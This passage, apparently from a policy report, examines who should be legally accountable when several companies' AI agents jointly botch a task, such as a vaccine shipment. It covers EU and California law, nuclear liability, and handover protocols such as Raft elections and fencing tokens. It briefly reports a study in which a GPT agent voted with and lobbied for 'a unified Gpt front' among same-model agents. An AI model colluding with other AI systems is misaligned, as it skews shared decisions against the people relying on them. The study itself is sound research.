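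A deployer that starts a task for its business is better placed to be the controller. It knows what the task is for and what would count as failure, and it can refuse to begin until it has the assurances it wants. US law already gives it some responsibility. Gabison and Xian explain that a principal can be liable for choosing an agent carelessly, and that when this agent chooses others, the issue is more likely to be careless supervision. The care required depends on the stakes, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday.

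The orchestrator's developer could write a check once and use it for every customer, which would probably cost far less than $3,000 an order. This makes the developer a strong candidate for controller where errors recur, and for consumer tasks with no business deployer behind the user. But Kolt worries that a stricter standard for specialised agents would discourage companies such as OpenAI and Google from building them, and leave the work to smaller companies with less reliable products. Making every orchestrator's developer a controller could have the same effect.

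The model developer is further from the task. It can test and retrain the model, which may run several of the agents involved, but it wouldn't normally know that a particular number describes a vaccine. It could be responsible for defects in the model without becoming the controller of every order that uses the model.

A platform could apply an automatic check for missing units to every agent it connects, which none of the four parties could do alone. Gabison and Xian describe platforms that run their own agents to improve security or detect collusion. But a platform's liability may depend on how much control it exercises, so it could reduce that liability by supervising less. Kolt warns that tying liability to actual control would give anyone operating an agent the same perverse incentive. A better test would be what control a party could reasonably have exercised.

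For most business tasks, the deployer that starts the work seems the best controller, if it can get information and cooperation from the other parties. A platform is a better choice when all the agents work under its rules. Some statutes already assign duties by role, though not for a whole group of agents from different companies.

### A company run by AI agents

Most proposals hold people and existing organisations accountable rather than the agent, partly because an agent has no money of its own and may no longer exist when the victim complains. Kolt points out that if liability depended on culpability, the companies that design and operate agents could cite the agents' autonomy to absolve themselves. Gabison and Xian add that current agents cannot genuinely consent to act for someone, as agency law requires, and that attempts to present an AI system as a distinct legal entity have failed.

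Arbel and colleagues agree that the law must be able to trace an agent's acts to a human, but they doubt that human liability will be enough. The human may be bankrupt, abroad or impossible to find, and even a careful owner cannot foresee or watch every decision an agent makes. They compare relying on human liability alone to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's violence but never the employee, who was best placed to prevent it.

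One proposed controller is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name, and its owners must disclose who they are. An AI manager holds a master cryptographic key and issues limited permissions to other agents, which may use models from several companies. For example, one agent might be allowed to view network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier could confirm these permissions almost instantly in a public registry. Anything an agent does with the A-corp's credentials counts as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp cannot escape liability by blaming the agent.

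Arbel and colleagues expect this to influence the agents themselves. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and a court that awards damages against an A-corp takes some of those resources away. The AI manager would therefore give broad permissions only to agents it trusted, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. The evidence for this prediction includes an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, but that is very different from running a company.

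A single A-corp could be the controller for the vaccine order if all four companies' agents used its credentials. It would count as an organisation, so it could formally hold the role, but its owners might never direct anything. The freight company might well refuse this arrangement, because an outside AI manager would then decide what its agent was allowed to do. If each company's agent used a separate A-corp, the registry could help show whose agent wrote 46, but the four entities would still dispute who answers for the loss.

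Limited liability is another weakness. Owners would normally lose only what they had invested, and an A-corp with less than $60,000 would have too little at stake to justify the $3,000 check. Courts could hold owners personally liable if they underfunded the A-corp, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide fraud. Arbel and colleagues are also open to unlimited liability if experience shows it is necessary.

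They do not think voluntary registration would be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle had no chance to check its credentials, and some buyers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They would eventually require agents to register before taking significant actions and require businesses to verify them, possibly with joint liability for businesses that don't. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed partly by software, but the registry does not exist.

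### Power over competitors

Making an orchestrator's developer or a platform the controller could harm competition. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) describes how an orchestrator can decide which specialist service gets the work, how to rank the alternatives and when to substitute its owner's product. Open protocols do not prevent this, because they can specify how one agent calls another but usually do not determine which agent gets the call.

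A controller would also have powers such as demanding records from a competitor's agent or excluding it as unsafe. It could abuse these powers to favor its own agents, but liability alone might lead even an honest controller to favor them. A company that must pay for every spoiled shipment has good reason to prefer its own freight agent to a rival's, because it can inspect only its own.

One reply is that the orchestrator already has most of this power, so leaving it unaccountable would not make the market more open. Lawmakers could also limit the controller's powers, for example by letting it use a competitor's records only for the current task and requiring it to explain any exclusion.

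Hydari and Muzaffar argue instead that specialists can protect themselves by keeping control of what makes their work defensible, including the evidence, the review process and the final sign-off. An orchestrator may be able to imitate an audit firm's document extraction, but a signed audit opinion and the records behind it would be much harder to replace. Hydari and Muzaffar suggest that a firm can open up the work that is easy to verify and keep the work for which it must remain responsible. Their argument is theoretical, with illustrations from fields such as law and procurement, and they do not measure how well this protects specialists in practice.

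It also creates a difficulty for the controller, which may need records that specialists have a commercial reason to keep to themselves. Hydari and Muzaffar warn against separating formal accountability from control over the evidence needed to justify the work. This would happen if a controller answered for the freight company's deliveries without seeing the company's temperature logs.

Making the deployer the controller avoids some of these problems, since a clinic does not compete with freight companies. But the clinic would probably direct the other agents through its purchasing agent, and developer A would still design how that agent ranks them. The clinic would need to see and change those rankings, or developer A could keep favouring its own services while the clinic was accountable for the results.

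## Controllers fixed by law

No agreement bound the clinic and the three companies in the vaccine order, so nobody had appointed a controller. A law can fill that gap with a fixed assignment, which names the controller in advance by its role. Any party that in fact fills the role defined in the statute has the controller's duties, whether or not it agreed to them. Data protection law already works this way. A company that decides why and how to process personal data is the data controller, even if a contract names somebody else.

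A fixed assignment also protects people who signed no contract, such as a patient who receives a spoiled vaccine. But legislators have to define the role before they know the task, so their definition may fit several companies or none. Applying current European and Californian law to the vaccine order produces both problems.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides duties among the companies that build and use AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Model providers develop general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. System providers supply applications, which often contain one of those models. Deployers use a system under their own authority.

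If the vaccine order had happened in the EU, developers A to D would each have been the provider of one agent, and the clinic and the three companies would each have been the deployer of one. Nobody would have been the provider of all four agents together. That would probably change only if one company sold the combination as a single system under its own name.

Most duties on systems apply only to high-risk ones. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* lists the high-risk areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, as well as safety components of regulated products. Buying vaccines and booking a truck probably fall outside them. However, Gardhouse and colleagues report that under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts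 and terms of service. A general office assistant could therefore be high-risk even when it orders vaccines, while the specialised freight agent that made the fatal booking might not be.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved their start to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. It cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments as reasons compliance was harder than expected. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

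Once they start, a company could become a provider without meaning to. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the amended text, lists three ways: putting its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the clinic told its purchasing agent to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the clinic would replace developer A as the provider of that system, because emergency triage is a high-risk use.

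Developer A would then have to give the clinic technical documentation, tell it about known failure modes and let it test the agent. But developer A would not have to do any of this if it had clearly specified beforehand that its agent was not to become a high-risk system. In that case, the clinic would still have all the provider's duties but would be much less able to fulfill them.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with AI systems, tools or services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier will give. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles the Act defines. If the purchasing agent were high-risk and picked a freight agent halfway through an order,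 the companies would have no time to negotiate an agreement. It is also unclear whether the freight agent would count as part of the purchasing agent's system. If it were a separate system, Article 25 might not require an agreement.

The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which would make it easier for companies to agree on them before they meet. Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, and the European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages them to document their work. If the shipment record's temperature field came from a free software library, the library's developers would owe the other companies nothing under Article 25.

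Regulators enforce the Act, and it gives individuals no right to sue, so even a clear breach would not get the clinic its money back. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in the second half of 2025, leaving liability largely to national law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Italy has since introduced a rebuttable presumption of causation for people harmed by AI systems, in force since 30 September 2026. Such a presumption can help a claimant link a system to the harm, but it does not by itself settle which of four companies should pay.

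### What duties by role leave out

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act gives duties to parties that may be unable to perform them. A deployer must rely on the developer's information to manage risks, but the developer cannot foresee every tool and permission the agent will have. They think deployers also need technical means to monitor and override agents. When agents from different companies interact, managing the risk requires information about the whole group, which no participant has. They suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report. Pooled reports could help regulators notice that missing units keep ruining shipments, but would not stop a truck already on the road.

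Gardhouse and colleagues consider tool providers the hardest case. Outside tools largely determine what an agent can do, but the companies that make them are usually neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act affects them mainly through contracts. Developer C would still be a provider, because its freight agent is itself an AI system. The gap concerns the ordinary software that agents use, such as a shipment form with a temperature field but no unit. The maker of that form would have no role of its own under the Act, although a small change to the form would have saved the vaccines.

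The duty to report serious incidents has a similar weakness. Providers of high-risk systems must report an incident when they can establish a causal link to their system, and the evidence for that link may be spread across several companies. In a case like the vaccine order, each provider could check its own records, see that its agent had followed instructions, and report nothing.

Some American laws base duties on who developed a system rather than on its intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues cite California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which apply to large developers. This approach removes the need to classify every agent, but it leaves out smaller companies, which may well have developed the agent that books the wrong truck.

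### Product liability and the spoiled vaccines

Another European law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), covers compensation. A victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The UK has no equivalent yet, though Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Law Commission proposed treating software and AI similarly.

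The Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. A recent correction moved that date forward by one day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Member states have until 9 December to pass national laws. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Agents already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software, but a substantially updated agent can count as a new product.

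The clinic could not use the Directive to recover its $200,000, because only natural persons can claim and the Directive does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. But suppose nobody notices that the vaccines are spoiled, and a patient who receives one catches the disease it should have prevented. The patient could claim for the injury if a defect in one of the agents caused it.

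The number 46 would not be such a defect, because the Directive does not treat information as a product. The patient would have to identify a defect in the software that wrote a temperature without a unit, or in the software that accepted it. A court judging whether a product is defective considers the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A purchasing agent built to exchange records with unfamiliar agents might therefore be defective for passing on ambiguous numbers, even if another company's agent wrote them.

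Developer A could also be liable for a defect in the freight agent if that agent was a component of its product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component, along with the component's maker, when the connection was within the manufacturer's control, which includes connections it authorised or consented to. If developer A advertised the freight agent as part of its ordering service, the connection would probably meet that test. Making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit others does not count as consent, so supporting an open protocol such as A2A would not be enough.

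The text leaves unclear whether developer A authorised the connection if its own software picked the freight agent, which is the most important case. If a court decided that it did, developers of orchestrators would be liable for many defects in agents they had never heard of. If the court decided that it did not, developers could reduce their liability by leaving the choice to the software.

Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable to the patient, and national law decides how they divide the cost. Neither a contract nor a third party's contribution to the harm can limit what the patient receives. But a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the manufacturer's instructions.

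If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the Directive also lets the victim claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if neither exists in the EU, a company that handles warehousing and dispatch. If the victim cannot identify any of these, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month. The same applies to some online marketplaces. A similar rule would be useful where agents deal with unfamiliar agents, because it gives a party the victim can reach a strong reason to find out who is behind them. But that party is liable because it is easy to reach, and it may have no power over the agents.

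### California's ban on blaming the AI

California took a narrower approach in Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers wanted to block an argument that a company might make, that its AI's own decision broke the chain of causes between the company's conduct and the harm. Under ordinary tort law, an independent force can break that chain.

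Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

If the clinic sues in California, the freight company cannot defend itself by saying that its agent chose the truck, but it can point to the wholesaler's omission of the unit. The wholesaler can reply that a careful carrier would have asked what the number meant. Developer A can argue that it could not have foreseen such a record from an agent it knew nothing about. A defendant may even argue that the clinic was careless to let an agent spend $200,000 without a check. These arguments all concern human choices, as the legislators intended, but the court must still choose among the companies.

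Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact. As the section is worded, every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI allegedly responsible loses the defence. The section is harder to apply when a company blames someone else's AI. The freight company, for example, did not build the wholesaler's agent, so a court would have to decide whether accepting a record from that agent counts as using it.

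### Presuming that the orchestrator's developer is responsible

Srinivasan suggests that legislators who extend AB 316 should also decide how to divide liability among developers whose agents combined without a person's direct approval. Srinivasan lists three options without choosing among them: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility. Only the presumption would assign primary responsibility to one party in advance, and no legislature appears to have adopted it.

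Under this presumption, the clinic would have to show that developer A's agent orchestrated the order and that the agents' joint work caused the loss. Developer A would then have to prove that it should not bear primary responsibility. The clinic would not have to reconstruct what passed between four companies' agents, which is the hardest part of the case.

Developer A, however, never chose the freight agent. Courts have rules for companies that assemble products from other companies' parts, but Srinivasan points out that those rules assume fixed parts chosen beforehand. Here the software did the assembling while the order was under way. How fair the presumption would be depends on how the freight agent joined the task.

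| How the freight agent joined | What developer A could have done | Fit of the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A put it on an approved list | Tested it with the purchasing agent | Strong |
| The purchasing agent found it in an open directory | Set conditions for choosing agents and sending them work | Fairly strong |
| The clinic insisted on it | Warned the clinic and checked the messages | Weak |
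| The wholesaler's agent brought it in | Required approval before any further delegation | Weak, unless developer A allowed such delegation freely |
| The agents negotiated as equals | Improved its own agent only | None, because nobody orchestrated the task |

The open directory is the important case, because Developer A did not choose the freight company but did decide how its agent would choose one. It could have made the agent reject carriers without experience of refrigerated goods, or refuse to send any temperature without a unit. Not having picked the carrier is therefore a poor excuse for careless selection rules.

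But developer A cannot test every agent that might answer a request, so the law would have to define what counts as a rebuttal. If developer A could rebut the presumption just by showing that another company made a mistake, the presumption would rarely matter, since the other agents will usually have contributed something. If the law allowed no rebuttal, developer A would in effect insure every agent its own agent might meet, and would probably let its agent work with only a few partners. A middle course would let developer A rebut the presumption by proving that it took reasonable precautions in how its agent chose other agents and delegated work to them.

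Even then, the presumption would suit consumer tasks better than business tasks in which the deployer sets the rules. For example, a hospital group that rewrites the selection rules for its own purchasing has taken over the decision that justified the presumption. The law could let the developer rebut the presumption by proving that the deployer changed the rules, provided that the deployer had the information to do so safely.

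### The company behind a self-driving car

Britain already requires one company to be responsible for a self-driving car, even when several companies built it. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it has an "authorised self-driving entity", which might be the carmaker or the developer of the driving software. This company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent to do the job. It is generally responsible for making sure the car keeps driving itself safely and legally, and regulators can fine it or order it to put problems right.

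The person in the driver's seat is called the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, this person cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding, but still has other duties, such as keeping the car insured. If the person needs to take over, the car gives a warning and enough time to respond, after which the person is responsible for the driving. For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator to oversee the vehicle.

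Although one company answers to the regulator, the car's insurer compensates the victim first, under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The victim therefore does not have to prove which sensor or line of code failed, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Most of this has not yet been tested on the road. The 2024 Act needs detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government was aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027.

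The arrangement is practical for cars because their parts are combined before use. The cameras, brakes and software may come from dozens of suppliers, but one company can test them together, submit the whole car for approval before anybody travels in it, and usually update the parts later. The agents in the vaccine order came together only after the work had begun, so nobody could have submitted the combination for approval beforehand. A collision between two self-driving cars from different companies is a closer comparison. Each car has its own responsible entity, but the Act does not appoint one for the pair.

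The British model could suit a marketplace with a fixed membership. Its operator could apply for approval, admit only agents that met the conditions, and answer to a regulator for how they worked together. The operator could not test every combination, since even 50 agents can form 230,300 groups of four. So the regulator would have to approve the rules for connecting agents, such as a required unit for every measurement, and the operator would have to show that its software enforced them.

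### The operator of a nuclear plant

Nuclear law goes further by making one party liable and protecting the others. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if it was not careless. Under this approach, known as channelling, victims generally cannot sue the company that built the reactor, even if a faulty part caused the accident. The operator must have insurance or other financial security, and national law usually limits the amount it can owe. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not change this, because it excludes nuclear accidents covered by conventions that member states have ratified.

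The United States achieved a similar result differently. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a supplier can still be legally liable, but the operator's financial protection also covers the supplier. American reactor operators share the cost of a large accident through a pool, which provides roughly $16 billion when combined with their individual insurance.

Channelling had practical advantages for victims, insurers and suppliers. Victims did not have to work out which of many contractors was to blame. Insurers could concentrate their limited capacity on one policy for each plant instead of spreading it over every supplier. Suppliers were reluctant to build reactors without protection from enormous claims. After India's 2010 liability law let operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment, foreign reactor companies were slow to sell there.

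It also helped that there were few plants, each with a fixed location and a licensed operator that controlled the site. Exclusive liability removes much of a supplier's financial reason to be careful, but nuclear regulators set standards for safety equipment and inspect it. No comparable inspection system exists for AI agents.

Cristian Trout applies the nuclear precedent to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Trout would make developers of the most advanced models strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. These developers would have to carry insurance. Based partly on what nuclear insurers have done, Trout expects insurers to study how such losses might arise, monitor the developers and lobby for stricter regulation.

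The leading model developers, like nuclear operators, are few and easy to find, which favours this proposal. But Trout's rule covers only catastrophes, so it would not apply to a spoiled shipment worth $200,000. Extending it to ordinary losses would make developers liable for losses from tasks they know little about. The law would also need a rule for deciding which developer is exclusively liable when a catastrophe involves agents running on different developers' models.

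Under the nuclear conventions, if an accident makes more than one operator liable and nobody can separate the damage each caused, the operators are jointly and severally liable. Channelling therefore resolves disputes between a plant and its suppliers, but does not single out one operator when several plants are involved. The companies in the vaccine order are more like separate plants, since each ran its own agent and none supervised the others.

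When nuclear material moves between plants, however, the Paris Convention keeps the sending operator liable until the receiving operator accepts liability in a written contract or, if the contract does not settle the matter, takes charge of the material. A similar rule for the vaccine order would have kept the clinic answerable for the transport until the freight company agreed in writing to take over.

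## Controllers assigned for each task

Under task assignment, the parties choose a controller for one task, and it holds the role until the task ends or another party takes over. This applies an idea like the Paris Convention's transport rule to the whole role of controller. It suits orders like the clinic's because the parties can choose after the agents have found each other.

Computer scientists have good methods for choosing which machine should run a shared task. These methods can select a lead agent, but they do not make any company accountable for the result. A task assignment has to establish both a lead agent and an accountable company at every step.

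| Step | Lead agent | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | An agent describes the work and invites bids | The announcement states which losses the controller will cover |
| Selection | Agents compare bids or vote | The parties check that the company can pay |
| Acceptance | The chosen agent takes the job | Somebody with authority commits the company |
| Work | The agent directs the others | The company supervises and can stop the work |
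| Handover | Another agent takes over | The old company answers until a new one accepts |
| Release | The agent reports and stops | The company still answers for harm that appears later |

### Bidding for the work

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for computers to share work by bidding for it. A computer with a task to assign becomes the task's manager and announces it with a brief description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should include, and a deadline. Idle computers compare announcements and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager ranks the bids, awards the contract, and receives reports as the work goes on. A contractor can split its task and invite bids on the parts, becoming the manager of those parts. A manager can end a contract early, which also ends any subcontracts.

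Smith simulated a network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic. Each sensor bid for work from the nearest manager, and each manager chose sensors that together covered its area, so the match depended on both sides' choices. For the vaccines, the purchasing agent could have announced a shipment that must stay at or below 8°C and invited bids only from carriers with refrigerated trucks, which would have excluded the ordinary truck.

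A bid in this protocol commits the winning computer only to adding the job to its queue. If a contractor fails, the manager announces the task again, and nobody owes compensation. That is enough for computers cooperating in a single system. Separate companies also need the announcement to state what the winner will be responsible for, such as the value of the cargo from collection until the clinic has inspected it.

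Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss this protocol in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal without experiments. Their agents would bid for work in open markets, under contracts that penalise breaches and compensate the contractor if the customer cancels. The parties would agree beforehand on what evidence will prove that the job is complete, and an agent that could not supply it would have to decline the job. If the clinic had required a temperature log, a report saying that the delivery had stayed within limits would not have released the payment. But the team points out that A2A has no built-in way for agents to negotiate scope, cost and liability before they start.

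### Electing a lead agent

An auction needs a manager to run it. If the orchestrator fails, the other agents have to choose exactly one replacement. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, a method that solves this problem for groups of servers that keep identical records. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each of which begins with an election.

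The leader regularly sends the other servers a short message to show it is still running. If a server receives no message for a set time, it raises the term number by one, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each server can vote only once per term, and a candidate needs a majority of all the servers, including any that are offline. In a group of five, two winners in the same term would need six votes, so at least one server would have to vote twice. If the votes split and no candidate wins, a new term begins. Each server waits for a random time before starting an election, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, so one usually asks for votes before the rest.

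A former leader may come back online with no record that it has been replaced. Its messages still carry the old term number, so the other servers reject them, and it steps down once it receives the higher number. Servers also vote only for candidates whose records are at least as up to date as their own, so a new leader always has every entry the group had already confirmed.

Raft assumes that servers may crash but otherwise follow the protocol. An agent that voted for two candidates in the same term could cause two leaders to be elected, and agents from competing companies may have reasons to vote twice.

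Researchers have begun to use such elections with AI agents. The protocol in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) allows at most one leader per term, and the agents elect a new one if that leader becomes unreachable. *AgentsNet* (2025), a test of coordination, includes a task that a group passes only if exactly one agent answers that it is the leader.

Agents do not always vote on merit, though. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes an election game among agents running on different models. One GPT agent switched its vote to another GPT agent and urged a third to join them in "a unified Gpt front". If agents in a real task voted this way, the developer with the most agents would tend to win.

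Even a fair vote cannot make a company liable. In the vaccine order, three agents could elect the freight agent as controller, and their companies might be glad to leave the $200,000 risk with the freight company, but that company would still have to agree to bear it.

### Who stands behind an agent's promise

In a chain of contracts, each party is normally liable to the one that hired it. If A hires B and B hires C, A can hold B liable for C's mistakes, and B can try to recover the money from C. Tomašev and colleagues worry that in long chains, the person at the start cannot reasonably audit agents many steps away. They propose a liability firebreak, a point fixed by contract at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. Irreversible actions would need stricter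 firebreaks.

Suppose the clinic puts a firebreak just before the truck booking. A freight company that accepted liability would have good reason to buy the $3,000 check. With the check, the risk would cost it an average of $5,000 an order, made up of $3,000 for the check and $2,000 for the 1% of shipments that still spoil. The clinic was losing $12,000 on average, so both would gain if the clinic paid the freight company, for example, an extra $8,000. If they could not agree on a price, the freight agent would have to stop and ask the clinic's manager. Asking would help only if the manager could see from the request that the temperature had no unit and the truck had no cooling.

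In *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, Sun (2026) would instead divide accountability along the chain according to how much authority each agent passes on. Suppose the clinic gives its purchasing agent 80% of the authority over the order, and that agent passes half of its share to the freight agent. Each agent is then accountable for 40% of the outcome. Sun states that the agents' shares always add up to 100%, but under the paper's formula they add up to 80% here. The remaining 20% presumably stays with the clinic.

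Sun's shares are meant for audits, and there are no experimental results yet. If they were used to assign liability, they would have the same weakness as splitting the loss equally. In a longer chain, every share could fall below 30%, the level at which the $3,000 check becomes worth buying.

A firebreak avoids that problem by making one party liable for everything. But an agent has no money of its own, so somebody else must guarantee its promises. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) applies Promise Theory, which studies cooperation between independent actors. Its basic rule is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself." Burgess also holds that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it.

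Together, these principles leave a gap, because the freight company would be responsible for what its agent did, but the agent could not commit the company to cover other companies' failures.

Burgess writes about cause and control, but courts may judge responsibility differently. They can hold a company to a promise that its representative appeared to have authority to make. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. But that case involved a small sum and the airline's own service, not insurance for a chain of other companies' agents. Burgess notes that users often accept a service at their own risk through its terms and conditions, so the freight company's terms might exclude the liability its agent had just accepted.

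Before relying on the promise, the clinic should ask for proof that a person at the freight company authorised the agent to accept liability. The proof should specify the kind of task and the maximum amount. A signed digital credential could serve as this proof. Without it, the clinic should have the agent stop at the firebreak.

### A handover in the vaccine order

Suppose the clinic is the controller, and its purchasing agent goes offline before requesting a truck. The four companies have agreed that another agent may take over after ten minutes of silence.

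| Time | Event | Lead agent | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The purchasing agent goes offline in term 1 | None working | Clinic |
| 10:10 | The other three agents elect the wholesaler's agent for term 2 | Wholesaler's agent | Clinic |
| 10:15 | The wholesaler's manager signs an acceptance | Wholesaler's agent | Wholesaler |
| 10:20 | The wholesaler's agent arranges a refrigerated truck | Wholesaler's agent | Wholesaler |
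| 10:25 | The purchasing agent returns and requests the cheapest truck | Wholesaler's agent | Wholesaler |

All three remaining agents had to vote the same way, because a majority of four is three. The freight agent took part in the election, so it can reject a request that still carries the term 1 number. But the purchasing agent might also tell an outside warehouse to load the vaccines onto the first truck that arrives, and the warehouse did not vote and may not have heard about the change.

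The standard protection is a fencing token, a number that increases each time the role passes to a new holder. In an example from Kleppmann (2016), a program with token 33 freezes, and another program takes over with token 34 and saves its work. When the first program resumes, the storage system rejects its changes because a change with token 34 has already been processed.

The receiving system must do this checking because the returning program could check its own status and then freeze again before acting, or its message could arrive late. Kleppmann mentions an incident at the software company GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds.

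The term number can serve as the token in the vaccine order, but the warehouse will refuse instructions from term 1 only if it has already received the number for term 2. The wholesaler's agent should therefore send the new number to every system involved and wait for replies before doing anything else. Its own instructions also need checking, because it could just as easily send a temperature without a unit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies fencing to AI agents that write software, and a change with a current number must still pass the normal checks.

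The time limit is difficult to set because AI agents can be slow. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a system that gives an agent 30 seconds by default to change a shared document. If the agent takes longer, the system can undo a valid change. A longer limit protects slow agents, but it leaves the task without a leader for longer when an agent has failed.

The vaccine order has no working lead agent for ten minutes. For the next five minutes, the clinic is accountable for an order that another company's agent is running. Tomašev and colleagues suggest naming a backup agent in the original contract, which would take over automatically if the first agent misses a deadline. If the backup's company accepted the controller's duties in the same contract, it could become controller at the moment its agent takes the lead. Otherwise, the old controller should keep the role until the new one accepts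 it, and a default rule should cover cases in which nobody does.

The team would also allow automatic replacement only when a failure is reversible. If the failure is serious and irreversible, the work should stop or go to a person. The wholesaler's agent could therefore collect quotes at 10:10 but should not move any vaccines before 10:15. Waiting periods and higher fees for frequent handovers would discourage agents from passing a task back and forth.

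### How emergency services change commanders

American emergency services use the Incident Command System to decide who is in charge at a fire or flood. The responder who arrives first takes command, and others may take over as the situation changes. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Lesson 7 Overview* lists reasons for transferring command, such as a more complex incident, a tired commander or a legal requirement.

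A more qualified person who arrives later does not automatically take command, and may leave the current commander in place and monitor the work. The same restraint makes sense for agents, because information can be lost each time the controller changes.

The outgoing commander should brief the incoming one, face to face if possible, on matters such as the current situation, the objectives, the resources already on their way and any concerns. A new Raft leader has complete records, but in the vaccine order those records would contain only the number 46, whereas a briefing could include a warning that nobody had confirmed the unit.

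An incident commander is more like a lead agent than a controller. According to FEMA's *Lesson 3 Overview*, an official who delegates authority to a commander keeps ultimate responsibility for the incident. A fire can therefore have several commanders while one agency stays responsible throughout. The clinic could copy this by running its own backup agent. If the first agent failed, the clinic would still be the controller, and no other company would have to accept the role.

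But in FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic*, the organisation with primary responsibility for an incident designates its commander, and none of the four companies in the vaccine order clearly has that responsibility. The system also does not always produce a single commander. When several agencies have authority over an incident, they can form a Unified Command and run the response jointly.

The emergency services' paperwork would help with disputes over when a task began. FEMA's sample letter of delegation identifies the incident and the commander, sets financial limits and gives the time the authority takes effect. Everyone working on the incident should be told that time. Companies could sign a similar record for each task and include the term number, because computer clocks can be wrong and, as Kleppmann notes, even jump backwards.

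Even an exact time doesn't settle who answers for earlier mistakes. Suppose the freight company had become the controller at 10:15. It could argue that the wholesaler left out the unit at 9:50, when the clinic was still in charge. The acceptance should therefore state whether it covers mistakes that other parties have already made. The clinic would be best protected if it did, but a company would probably want a thorough briefing before agreeing.

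### When the task ends

The *Fireline Handbook*, a guide for American firefighters, requires continuous command until all resources are released. FEMA recommends that a delegation of authority specify what the commander must achieve before being released. For the vaccine order, the controller could be released once the clinic has inspected the temperature log, rather than when the truck arrives.

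Tomašev and colleagues propose that a contractor post a bond before starting work. The result counts as a success unless the customer posts a matching bond and challenges it within a set period. If software cannot resolve the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides who gets the money. A mistake found after the period ends would damage the contractor's reputation, but the contractor might owe nothing.

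That is too weak for the vaccine order, because a patient might catch a disease months after receiving a spoiled vaccine, when the bond is no longer in place. The lead agent can stop work once the clinic accepts the delivery, but its company should remain liable for as long as the law allows claims.

### Bidders with little to lose

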